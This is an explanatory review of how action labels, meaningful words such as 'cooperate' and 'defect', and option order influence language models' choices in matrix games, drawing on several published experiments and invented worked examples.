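# Action Labels and Option Order in Language-Model Matrix Games

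## What should and should not change a choice in a matrix game

In a matrix game, two players each choose an action at the same time, and a table gives both players' payoffs for every combination of actions. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first tested it in 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Researchers now give the same games to language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, and treat the choices as evidence of how cooperative or strategically able a model is.

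To do this, an experimenter has to turn the table into sentences. The sentences need an action label for each action, which is the word, letter or symbol that names it in the prompt, and they have to mention one action before the other. The labels and the order don't change what anyone earns, but they can change what a model answers. If cooperation is labelled J, a reply that looks like cooperation may reflect only a tendency to produce that letter.

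### A Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

Take the following payoffs, in points. The first number in each cell goes to you and the second to the other player.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives you more points in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The other player faces the same choice, so two players who each maximize their own points both defect and get 1 point each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either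 player could get 5 points instead of 3 by defecting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the dilemma by the order of its payoffs, whatever the specific numbers. The temptation to defect alone (5 here) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the payoff of a lone cooperator (0). The cooperative action is the one whose row holds the 3 and the 0, whether or not the prompt labels it "cooperate". The cooperation rate is the share of choices that go to this action, so choices are classified by payoff rather than by label.

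The Stag Hunt and mixed strategies also come up often in this literature. In a Stag Hunt, the reward for mutual cooperation is higher than the temptation. For example, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, a hare hunter gets 3 regardless, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and the better choice for each hunter depends on what they expect the other to do. A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities. This matters in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, because a player whose choice is predicted can be beaten.

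### How a model arrives at a letter

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Foster explains in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the model generates one token at a time and draws each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. The temperature, T, is a setting that adjusts this distribution before the draw, usually by raising every probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

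Suppose that a model has only two possible answers and that at temperature 1 it gives J a probability of 0.60 and F a probability of 0.40. At temperature 0.5 the probability of J rises to about 0.69, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.55. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so it answers J every time. It would do the same if the probabilities at temperature 1 were 0.51 and 0.49. In principle, repeating the prompt a hundred times at temperature 0 would provide no more information than running it once.

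In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) always took the most likely token and ran each game in four differently presented forms instead of repeating a prompt. They also recorded the probability the model gave to each of the two option letters when it chose, which shows how close the choice was.

An immediate answer consists only of the chosen label, with no written reasoning before it. Foster obtains one by telling the model to reply with only the letter of its choice. The choice then depends on the probabilities of a single token, so anything that makes J a likely token there also makes the model more likely to choose the action labelled J. In the other condition, Foster tells the model to think step by step and end with a fixed sentence stating its choice. The model then writes many tokens before the letter, and each becomes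 part of the text from which it predicts the next. By the time it reaches the letter, its written reasoning usually supports one of the options. Ferraz and colleagues therefore treat the internal state they record from GPT-OSS, which reasons in writing before it answers, as the trace of a choice already made.

Labels can still affect a choice when a model reasons first, because they appear in the reasoning too. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) includes two replies from a model to the same Stag Hunt. When A meant stag and B meant hare, the model chose B as the safer option because hare guaranteed at least 2 points. When the letters were swapped, it again chose B as the safer option, even though B now meant stag and its reply included the fact that B could yield 0. The example shows one way labels can affect reasoning, but it is little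 evidence of how often this happens now, because the study's models date from 2024 or earlier.

### The invariance requirement

Game theory has a precise sense in which two prompts can describe the same game. Let one game have payoff functions u₁ and u₂ for its two players, and a second game have payoff functions v₁ and v₂. A renaming φ pairs every action of each player in the first game with exactly one action of that player in the second. It carries the payoffs along if, for each player i and every combination of actions (a, b),

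uᵢ(a, b) = vᵢ(φ₁(a), φ₂(b)).

*Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) calls such a map a game isomorphism and treats the two games as having the same strategic structure. Reordering needs no separate rule, since swapping the first and second rows of a table amounts to swapping the names "row one" and "row two". *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related notion from John Nash's 1951 paper, called a symmetry, which is a map of this kind from a game onto itself that may also exchange the players.

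Treating games that differ only in their labels as equivalent is standard. *Strong isomorphism in Marinatto-Weber type quantum games* (2017) includes the result that relabelling players and strategies preserves the Nash equilibria, apart from their names. Ferraz and colleagues use the same equivalence to count games. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 tables for two players. Swapping the names of one player's actions, the other's, or both turns each table into another of the 576, so the tables fall into groups of four, leaving 144 different games.

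For an experiment on a language model the requirement has to concern probabilities of choice. Call one version of a prompt, fixed by its labels, the assignment of labels to actions and the listing order, a prompt variant. Write P(a | v) for the probability that the model, given variant v, answers with the label that v attaches to the underlying action a. Invariance then requires

P(a | v) = P(a | w)

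for every action a and any two variants v and w of the same game. If a model defects with probability 0.8 when defection is called F and comes second, it should defect with probability 0.8 when defection is called J and comes first.

The requirement on choice probabilities is stronger than the theorem about equilibria. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) calls a solution concept, a rule that assigns a set of strategy combinations to each game, "invariant" if payoff-respecting maps carry solutions to solutions. The Stag Hunt has one equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. A player who hunts stag whenever stag is called A and hare whenever stag is called B could therefore be playing her part in an equilibrium both times, but she would still break the requirement on choice probabilities.

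However, invariance does not determine which action is correct. A model that cooperates in 70 percent of its answers under every variant is fully invariant, even though defection dominates. So is a model that defects more often as the gain from defecting grows but makes occasional mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a long-running and disputed argument that a player facing an exact replica of herself should cooperate, since both will do the same thing. Someone who accepts this argument has an equally good reason to cooperate with a copy whether cooperation is called F or something else.

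In some games, the invariance requirement fully determines the choice probabilities. Foster's version of matching pennies, at its lowest prize setting, is unchanged when both players' actions swap names, so a player who satisfies invariance must choose each action with probability one half. A model that nearly always picks the option listed first in that game cannot be responding to the payoffs, because they give no reason to prefer either option.

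The equivalence assumes that the table contains everything the players care about and that the labels tell them nothing. A word such as "cooperate" can hint at what the experimenter approves of or what the other player will probably do, and in games where both players must choose the same option, a shared label can even help them coordinate. Foster, citing earlier experiments, points out that people also respond to striking labels and positions. A model can therefore violate the equivalence and still resemble people. But a violation does mean that the payoffs alone did not produce the choice, which matters to anyone who wants to report a cooperation rate as a property of the model.

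### The same dilemma in four prompts

The smallest useful test crosses two assignments of letters to actions with two listing orders. Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma from above in all four variants.

1. J cooperates and comes first: "You and another player each choose J or F. Both J: 3 points each. You J, they F: 0 for you, 5 for them. You F, they J: 5 for you, 0 for them. Both F: 1 point each. Reply with only J or F."
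2. J cooperates and comes second: "You and another player each choose F or J. Both F: 1 point each. You F, they J: 5 for you, 0 for them. You J, they F: 0 for you, 5 for them. Both J: 3 points each. Reply with only F or J."
3. F cooperates and comes second: "You and another player each choose J or F. Both J: 1 point each. You J, they F: 5 for you, 0 for them. You F, they J: 0 for you, 5 for them. Both F: 3 points each. Reply with only J or F."
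4. F cooperates and comes first: "You and another player each choose F or J. Both F: 3 points each. You F, they J: 0 for you, 5 for them. You J, they F: 5 for you, 0 for them. Both J: 1 point each. Reply with only F or J."

Foster reverses the payoff lines along with the options, as in these prompts. Ferraz and colleagues keep the payoff sentences in a fixed order and reverse only the options in the closing question, so "first" in their design refers only to an option's position in that question.

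Now imagine three simple players. One takes the dominant action, one always answers J, and one always names the option listed first.

| Prompt | Takes the dominant action | Always answers J | Always takes the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F (defects) | J (cooperates) | J (cooperates) |
| 2 | F (defects) | J (cooperates) | F (defects) |
| 3 | J (defects) | J (defects) | J (defects) |
| 4 | J (defects) | J (defects) | F (cooperates) |

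The player who always answers J has a letter preference, which is a tendency to answer with one label token rather than another, regardless of the action it names or its position in the list. The player who always takes the first option has a position bias, which is a tendency to choose the option listed first, or last, regardless of its label and payoffs. Both players cooperate in exactly half the prompts without using the payoffs.

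Fewer prompts would not be enough to distinguish these players. With prompt 1 alone, the answer J could come from a letter preference, a position bias or a settled willingness to cooperate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) has this problem. Its Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the one here and asks only for A or B, and A is always the cooperative action and always listed first. The paper describes the lack of swapped labels and reversed orders as an unresolved question of robustness.

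Prompt 3 swaps what the letters in prompt 1 stand for and keeps J first. The payoff-following player switches from F to J, while the other two answer J both times. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this pattern a position lock and describes it as tracking the letter, but a pair like prompts 1 and 3 cannot show whether the model is locked to the letter J or to the first place. The Stag Hunt replies from Herr and colleagues, with B chosen both times, are ambiguous in the same way if the listing order did not change. Pairing prompt 1 with prompt 2 instead identifies the first-option player, but it cannot distinguish a model that defects from one that merely favours F, because both would answer F twice.

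Real models seldom match one column exactly, because their answers are sampled and several tendencies can act at once. But the distinction does appear in the immediate answers that Foster collected. Gemma 4 31B mostly chose whichever option came first, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's answers depended on the letters and showed almost no overall preference for the option listed first.

A third effect comes from the meaning of a label, which letters such as J and F leave out. "Cooperate" is a meaningful label because its ordinary sense suggests how to act, while J is meant to be a neutral one. Herr and colleagues kept "cooperate", "defect" and the names of the games out of their prompts so that a model would have to work from the payoffs and not from what it had read about the game. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language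 Models*, instead called the cooperative action of a Prisoner's Dilemma "stag" and the other action "hare", without changing the payoffs. A model that followed the familiar hunting story would treat mutual stag hunting as a stable outcome, although with these payoffs each player would still earn more by switching to hare.

If "cooperate" and "defect" replace J and F in the four prompts, "cooperate" names the dominant action in two of them. A player who chooses by the word answers "cooperate" all four times, which is the same pattern as answering J all four times. This pattern shows that the label decided the answer, but not whether its meaning or the token itself was responsible. To find out, the experimenter has to change the labels again. A preference based on meaning should persist with other words that have the same meaning and disappear with meaningless labels. A letter preference is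 tied to particular tokens, so a new pair of letters may weaken it, reverse it or introduce a different one.

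## Naming the actions "cooperate" and "defect" or giving them neutral names

A model that answers "cooperate" whatever the payoffs are may be responding to the word's moral tone, to its memory of a famous game, or to a guess about which answer the experimenter wants. Any of these would produce four identical answers in the four-prompt test above. But they would lead to different behavior in new situations, so the cause matters for predicting that behavior.

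### How a word can move a choice

In ordinary English, "cooperate" suggests helping and "defect" suggests betrayal. Developers train chat models to give helpful and decent answers, so a model could lean towards "cooperate" before comparing the payoffs. If the words' moral weight causes this lean, other pairs with the same contrast, such as "share" and "steal", should move choices in the same direction. The effect should also appear in games that no textbook discusses.

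A second possibility is that the model recognises the game. "Cooperate", "defect" and a pair of prisoners often appear together in writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a model may repeat the advice in that writing instead of working through the table in the prompt. That advice is usually to defect in a single round, and often to play tit-for-tat in repeated rounds, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Recognition can therefore raise or lower the cooperation rate, while moral weight should only raise it. If recognition has an effect, naming the game in the prompt, which Herr and colleagues tested separately, should strengthen it. Another test uses well-known actions with no moral content, such as rock, paper and scissors.

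In psychology, demand characteristics are hints about the answer an experimenter wants. An experimenter can test for them by keeping the labels and changing what the prompt says about the experimenter's wishes, for example by adding that both actions are equally acceptable. If the difference in results between "cooperate" and a neutral label then shrinks, the hint probably explains part of that difference. This test is weaker than the others because the added sentence could also reduce the moral pull of the word "cooperate".

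### Exchanging the words and then removing them

In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) gave GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard version, two players who both "cooperate" serve 1 year each in prison, and two who both "defect" serve 3. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves 5. The flipped version exchanges the two words in the payoff rules, so two players who both "defect" serve 1 year each, and a player who says "cooperate" against "defect" goes free. By the definition given earlier, these are the same game with the names exchanged.

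Ong ran both versions under three wordings: one that calls the game an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, one that drops that name but keeps the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect", and one that calls the actions X and Y. Each model played each version 20 times with a request to reason first and 20 times without.

The paper reports how often models chose the action labeled "defect". In the flipped version, that action is the cooperative one by payoff, so a "defect" rate of d means a cooperation rate of 1 − d in the standard version and d in the flipped one. This table shows the cooperation rates in percent, with the standard version before the arrow and the flipped version after it.

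| | Game named | Game not named | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 100 → 0 | 100 → 35 | 95 → 100 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 100 → 0 | 100 → 70 | 75 → 70 |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 100 → 0 | 90 → 15 | 89 → 75 |
| Mistral-Nemo, immediate answer | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 90 |

A model that satisfied the invariance requirement would have the same number on both sides of the arrow. With the game named, both models answered "cooperate" in all 160 runs, so their cooperation rate fell from 100 percent to 0 when the labels were flipped, even though the game stayed the same. Only the comparison between versions shows that the models were choosing by the word, because neither answer is unreasonable on its own. Cooperating in the first round can make sense in a repeated game, and in the flipped version "cooperate" is the dominant action within a single round.

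The written reasoning suggests that the models recognized a familiar game and relied on what they remembered about it. Both models cited tit-for-tat, recalled that it starts by cooperating, and applied this to the action labeled "cooperate" without checking which action now had that role. When the prompt no longer named the game, GPT-4o still identified the Prisoner's Dilemma from the description. It correctly restated the new payoffs for matching choices, but said that a lone defector would go free, as in the usual version.

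Ong suggests that reasoning might make a model rely more on such presumptions, because GPT-4o adapted to the flipped payoffs less often when it reasoned first. The evidence is weak, because the comparison is between 7 and 14 answers out of 20 (two-sided Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.06) and Mistral-Nemo's small difference goes the other way.

With the actions named X and Y, the two versions produced similar cooperation rates. GPT-4o still recognised the structure of the game despite the neutral letters. In the flipped version it correctly described Y as the cooperative choice, so it must have worked out Y's role from the payoffs. Recognising the game did no harm here because the model attached the idea of cooperation to the right action.

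However, this last step changed much more than the action labels. The prisoners became players, the years in prison became dollars lost, and the "game" became a "competition". The improvement could have come from removing the labels "cooperate" and "defect", from removing the prison story, or from both. Separating these effects would take two more conditions, one with prisoners who choose X or Y and one with players who lose dollars and choose "cooperate" or "defect".

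The order of the options is a smaller concern. "Cooperate" always came before "defect" in the instructions, so a model that always chose the first option would also have answered "cooperate" every time. But X always came before Y too, and the models still chose Y in 43 to 53 percent of runs, averaged over the two versions. A general bias towards the first option is therefore an unlikely explanation, although position bias can differ between wordings.

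The sample is also small. A result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 percent (95 percent Wilson confidence interval). The 89 percent in the table comes from a reported rate of 0.11, which 20 valid answers cannot produce, so that cell is probably missing at least one reply. Mistral-Nemo also ran at temperature 0.3, which exaggerates its preferences in immediate answers, turning a 70 to 30 split into about 94 to 6.

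### Stag, hare and a reversed rock-paper-scissors

The experiment in which Georgousis and colleagues called the cooperative action "stag" is stronger evidence about the effect of labels, because it changed only the action names. Each player got 4 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 6 and the other player got 1. The prompt did not name the game and included an instruction for the model to maximize its points.

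Each game lasted 16 rounds, against either another instance of the same model or one of four simple programs. The models played each pairing five times, or twice in the conditions where a majority vote over several sampled answers decided each move. Rounds within a game are not independent because both players see the earlier rounds, so five games provide much less information than 80 independent choices would.

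Two sets of results in the appendix appear to be swapped. The tables headed as the label change show 96 points per game and a cooperation rate of 1.0, but with these payoffs, 16 rounds of mutual cooperation give 16 × 4 = 64 points. The figure of 96 fits the Stag Hunt payoffs that the study used in other conditions, where mutual cooperation gives 6 points a round. The tables headed as a joint change of labels and payoffs show 64 points, so they are probably the real results for the label change alone.

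If that reading is right, the effect of the new names depends on the model. The next table gives cooperation rates in games between two instances of the same model. Each figure is the average of the appendix's rounded rates for the nine pairings of three prompting styles, without majority voting.

| Model | "Cooperate" and "defect" | "Stag" and "hare" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 100% | 100% |
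| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 12% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 86% | 57% |

Mistral Large changed most, and its rate fell in all nine pairings. The smaller differences for the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 are hard to distinguish from chance because their results varied widely between repetitions. The study's main text also describes the stronger models as largely stable under new labels and Mistral Large as less consistent.

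Mistral Large cooperated less under the new names, which suggests that it wasn't following the familiar hunting story. That story should have made "stag" more attractive whenever the other player seemed likely to join in. The drop fits a model that cooperates partly because of the word "cooperate", although the mismatch between the new names and the payoffs could also have caused it. The experiment could not have detected an increase in the models already at 100 percent cooperation.

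The names also made some difference against the simple programs. One program alternated between defecting and cooperating whatever the model did, so the model earned most by always defecting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated with it in 30 to 50 percent of rounds under the original names, depending on the prompting style, and in 10 to 30 percent under "stag" and "hare", so it earned more points with the new names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no consistent shift, so the effect may be specific to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

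The apparent swap of tables also undermines the appendix's stronger claim that new names greatly delay a model's adjustment to a program that always defects. The study measures adjustment by the first round from which the model does at least as well as its opponent in 90 percent of the remaining rounds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not asked to reason, that round averaged 2.2 under the original names and 14.0 in the table headed as the label change, but only 1.8 in the table whose payoffs fit the label change. With the tables switched back, Llama 3.3 70B still adjusted later under the new names, at an average of round 6.4 compared with 2.8.

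Georgousis and colleagues reversed the rules of rock-paper-scissors, so that scissors beat rock, rock beat paper and paper beat scissors. None of these words is morally better than another, which makes the experiment a fairly clean test of memory for familiar rules. The equilibrium is still to choose each action one third of the time. A player who ignores the reversal but mixes evenly loses nothing, so forgetting it lowers the score only when a player tries to respond to a pattern in the other's moves.

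The models played 24 rounds per game with the same small numbers of repetitions. According to the study's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed relatively stable. Mistral Large, and to a lesser extent DeepSeek R1, became more variable, took longer to adjust to their opponents and sometimes moved away from mixing their moves evenly. This suggests that remembered rules can interfere with a game even when morality plays no part. A direct count of moves that followed the old rules would be stronger evidence, since a model can become more erratic for other reasons.

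### A neutral setting with L and R

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used neutral action names in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Their prompt describes "an interaction with another agent" over several rounds in which each side chooses L or R and receives points. It leaves out prisoners, the words "cooperate" and "defect", and any name for the game. L is the cooperative action, the payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1, as in the earlier example, and the model replies with a single character.

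They asked each model 50 times for its first move and 50 times for its response to each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50. Its last column comes from a separate prompt that describes a single interaction with no later rounds.

| Model | First of several rounds | After the other defected alone | After both defected | Single interaction |
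|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 0 | 21 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 28 | 50 |

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 switched from always cooperating to always defecting when the prompt removed the future rounds. Both prompts used the same labels in the same order, so neither a letter preference nor a position bias can explain the change by itself. These models were using information about the interaction, even without meaningful labels.

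Llama's 50 cooperative answers in the single interaction are harder to interpret, because L was always both the cooperative action and the first one listed. Llama's response to being exploited shows that it did not answer L every time, but a letter preference or position bias can be strong without deciding every answer. The 50 repetitions add little evidence, because Pal and colleagues chose nearly deterministic settings, including temperature 0 for four of the models.

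Pal and colleagues note that the payoffs in the neutral prompt come from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which made tit-for-tat famous. A model trained on text about those tournaments might recognise the numbers even when the actions are called L and R. The change in behaviour between repeated and single play could come from calculating with the payoffs or from following the textbook advice for each version of the game.

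A further experiment used less familiar payoffs. If both players chose L, each got 10 points, and if both chose R, each got x. If they chose differently, the player who chose L got 0 and the player who chose R got 10 + x. Switching from L to R therefore always gained a player x points, and the team raised x in steps from 0 to 10. At x = 9, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose L in only 5 of 50 first moves, compared with 50 at x = 0. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama hardly changed.

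At x = 10, mutual L and mutual R both give each player 10 points, so the players gain nothing by establishing mutual cooperation. These three models still opened with L in all 50 trials, whereas GPT-5 did so in 8. Choosing L instead of R lowers the player's own score by 10 points and raises the other player's by 10. Generosity could therefore explain the models' choice, but so could a habit of opening with the action that looks cooperative, or a bias towards L or the first option.

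Pal and colleagues also kept the action names and added one sentence about the aim to the same prompt. With "Maximize your own number of points", first-round cooperation dropped to 0 out of 50 for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and GPT-4o, while GPT-5 and Llama stayed at 50. With "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", GPT-5 fell to 7 and Llama to 11. Four sentences that encouraged fairness or kindness, including "Be a saint", brought every model to 50. "Play like a pro" left first moves almost unchanged but altered some later responses.

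These shifts do not violate the invariance requirement, since an instruction to exploit someone changes the model's goal. But they make it risky to compare meaningful and neutral labels across studies. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly defected under the meaningful labels used by Georgousis and colleagues and always cooperated in the first round under L and R. However, the first prompt told the model to maximize its points and the basic L and R prompt did not. Adding almost the same instruction to the L and R prompt removed its first-round cooperation completely, so the instruction, rather than the word "cooperate", may explain the difference.

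### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral names while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The stag and hare experiment gives the best evidence about labels because it changes only the names, but both of its pairs of names are meaningful. Ong's flipped prompts show that words can override payoffs, but not what models would choose if the same prompt used X and Y. Pal and colleagues never use the meaningful words.

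Two earlier studies came closer, according to the literature review by Pal and colleagues. Akata and colleagues changed the names of the actions when they tested GPT-4 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in other checks replaced points with dollars or coins. GPT-4 still cooperated until the other player defected once, then never cooperated again. Phelps and Russell varied the action labels for GPT-3.5 together with other features, such as the pronouns for the partner and whether the examples included reasoning. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. The GPT-4 result is a reason not to assume that action names influence every model, but how often a model cooperates can change moderately even when its overall pattern stays the same.

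In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game with punishment option* (2021), Mieth, Buchner and Bell made the missing comparison with human participants, calling the actions "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some and A and B for others. The game was otherwise identical, and after each round participants could pay to punish their partner. The moral labels made participants more likely to punish a partner who had defected, but increased cooperation only when their partners also punished defection.

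This suggests that moral words can influence players by reminding them of a social norm, and that the effect on cooperation may depend on whether anyone enforces the norm. An experiment on language models that records only a single choice could miss such an effect. "Cheat" is also a harsher word than "defect", so the effect in humans may differ in size with the usual labels. The design would still be easy to apply to language models, because it only requires replacing two names in an existing prompt.

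### Why C and D are not neutral letters

Shortening "cooperate" and "defect" to C and D makes a prompt look abstract without removing the meaning. Books and papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma routinely label the payoff table with these letters, and both Georgousis and colleagues and Pal and colleagues do so in their explanations. A model trained on this literature could easily associate C with "cooperate", especially when the payoffs have the familiar order. S and H can suggest stag and hare in the same way.

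The simplest way to check whether a model reads C and D as abbreviations is to swap the letters, so that D labels the action that is cooperative according to the payoffs. A model that reads them as abbreviations should tend to keep choosing C, even though it now labels defection, just as the models in Ong's study followed the word "cooperate". A model that simply prefers the token C would do the same, so the experimenter also needs to test the two letters in a task where "cooperate" and "defect" make no sense, such as a choice between two equal prizes. If the model favours C only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the letter's meaning there is the more likely cause.

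Other letters carry associations too. L and R can stand for left and right, and game theory textbooks often label the columns of a table with them, although neither letter usually means cooperation. An experimenter can reduce such associations but cannot assume that any pair is free of them for every model.

### When meaningful words belong in the experiment

Ong recommends task descriptions that are as symbolic and neutral as possible. This is good advice for testing whether a model can respond to payoffs, but it is less suitable for predicting what an agent will do at work, where its choices will seldom be called X and Y. An agent that manages a supply contract may have to choose between "honour the agreement" and "withdraw", and its operator needs to know how it responds to those words.

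A cooperation rate measured with neutral labels could understate or overstate how cooperative a model is when actions have meaningful names. A model that defects when the actions are called J and F might keep an agreement if the prompt calls it an agreement. Another model might cooperate reliably in the laboratory and then choose a harmful action because its name sounds responsible. Tests that use only neutral labels can't detect either problem, because both depend on what the names mean.

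For this purpose, the labels should come from the setting in which the agent will work, and the experiment should use several versions of them. If "honour", "keep" and "fulfil" all raise cooperation by a similar amount, the effect is more likely to come from their shared meaning than from one familiar word. Running the same payoffs with neutral labels gives a baseline, and the difference in cooperation rates measures the effect of the meaningful names.

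Swapping meaningful words, as Ong did, tests only how a model responds when the words conflict with the payoffs. A prompt in which mutual "defect" gives the best joint result reads oddly, and a careful reader might suspect a mistake. A model that follows the words there is ignoring the stated payoffs, but it might still read the payoffs properly when the two agree. An experimenter can test this by keeping the words in their natural places and changing the stakes, as Pal and colleagues did with the labels L and R. If a model always honours an agreement, however much payoff it gives up, the payoffs have little influence on its choice. If it honours the agreement less often as the loss grows, it is using both the words and the payoffs, and the experimenter can measure how large the loss must be before the model stops following the words.

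## Choosing letters and symbols when the model prefers some of them

Replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with J and F removes the labels' meaning, but the model can still favour one letter, whatever action it stands for. This preference need not have a reason that a person would recognise. It could come from how often each letter appeared in the training text, the kinds of text it appeared in, or the wording just before the answer.

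### How a letter adds to the payoffs

A language model gives every token a score, and the probability of sampling each token depends on the differences between scores. At temperature 1, the difference between two labels' scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, known as the log-odds. In a choice between the two labels, log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, while log-odds of 1 give the first label a chance of about 73 percent, 2 about 88 percent and 3 about 95 percent. Negative values mirror these, so −1 gives it about 27 percent.

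If the payoffs, the letter and the listing position each contribute separately to the score, their contributions add up:

log [P(cooperate) / P(defect)] = g + aℓ + bp.

The payoff term g is how strongly the payoffs push the model towards cooperation, and it is negative if they push it towards defection. The letter term ℓ is how much the model prefers J to F. It counts in favour of cooperation when J names the cooperative action (a = 1) and against it when F does (a = −1). The position term p is how much the model prefers the option listed first, with b = 1 when that option is cooperation and b = −1 when it is defection.

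Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, use a similar structure for exam questions. They treat the probability of an answer letter as the product of a prior for that letter and the model's belief about the option it labels, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum. Their prior combines the letter and position terms because A always comes first in an ordinary multiple-choice test.

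Suppose that the letter term is 1 and that position has no effect. The table shows how the cooperation rate changes as the payoffs favour defection more strongly. All the numbers are invented.

| Payoff term | J names cooperation | F names cooperation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| −3 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| −5 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 points |

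The letter preference is equally strong in every row, but an experimenter would probably miss it in the last one. Checking the labels in a game with an obvious answer is therefore a poor test of how they will affect a game where the choice is close. In matching pennies, where the payoff term should be zero, even a weak letter preference will show in the model's choices.

Adding a position term of 0.5 to the second row gives cooperation rates of 62, 38, 8 and 18 percent in the four earlier prompts. If tested with only one of these prompts, the same model could look fairly cooperative or almost entirely selfish, depending on which one was used.

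Temperature divides the sum, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles every term. At temperature 0, only the sign of the sum matters. A letter term of 1 then decides every answer if the payoff term is between −1 and 1, and has no effect otherwise.

### Early signs in games, exams and surveys

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* that GPT-3 preferred an action called U to one called V. In their game, the model had to work out that its opponent had a dominant action and choose the best reply, which was V. To remove the influence of the names, the team also ran the game with the payoffs of U and V swapped. Each model played ten games under each arrangement, and the paper reports its accuracy over all 20.

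A model that always answered U would score 50 percent on this measure. When asked directly for an action, GPT-3 found the best reply in only 1 of 20 games in one version and 2 of 20 in another. It must have chosen the worse action under both arrangements, so the preference for U cannot explain most of those answers. In these versions the team had made the worse action look better on average, and GPT-3 may have compared averages without predicting the opponent's move. The payoff term in the sum also covers such responses, since it measures the influence of the payoffs whether or not the model uses them well.

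The combined accuracy does not show how strong the preference for U was. Swapping only the payoffs leaves U listed before V, so the preference could have been for the first option rather than for the letter U. Herr and colleagues point out that Fan and colleagues did not investigate the preference further.

The later results from Herr and colleagues let us roughly separate the effect of an action's letter from the effect of its position in the list in matrix games. They listed A first in half of their prompts and B first in the other half, and each letter named each action equally often. The next table shows results for immediate answers, averaged over the two listing orders.

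| Model | A chosen in Stag Hunt | A chosen in Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 33% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 75% |

The models are old, but the table shows that models given the same prompts can differ in which letter they prefer. The averages only approximate the letter term, because some of the underlying rates were at or near 0 or 100 percent and had little or no room to move further.

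Zheng and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale, with 20 models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. Its accuracy on the full test was 53.1 percent, but rose to 68.2 percent when the team moved every correct answer to A and fell to 41.2 percent when they moved them all to D.

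Two changes to the questions tested whether the model preferred certain letters or certain positions. The first shuffled the letters, so that the options might appear in the order B, D, A, C. The second removed the letters and had the model select the text of an option. A position bias should persist without the letters, while a preference for particular tokens should persist when the letters are shuffled but disappear when they are removed.

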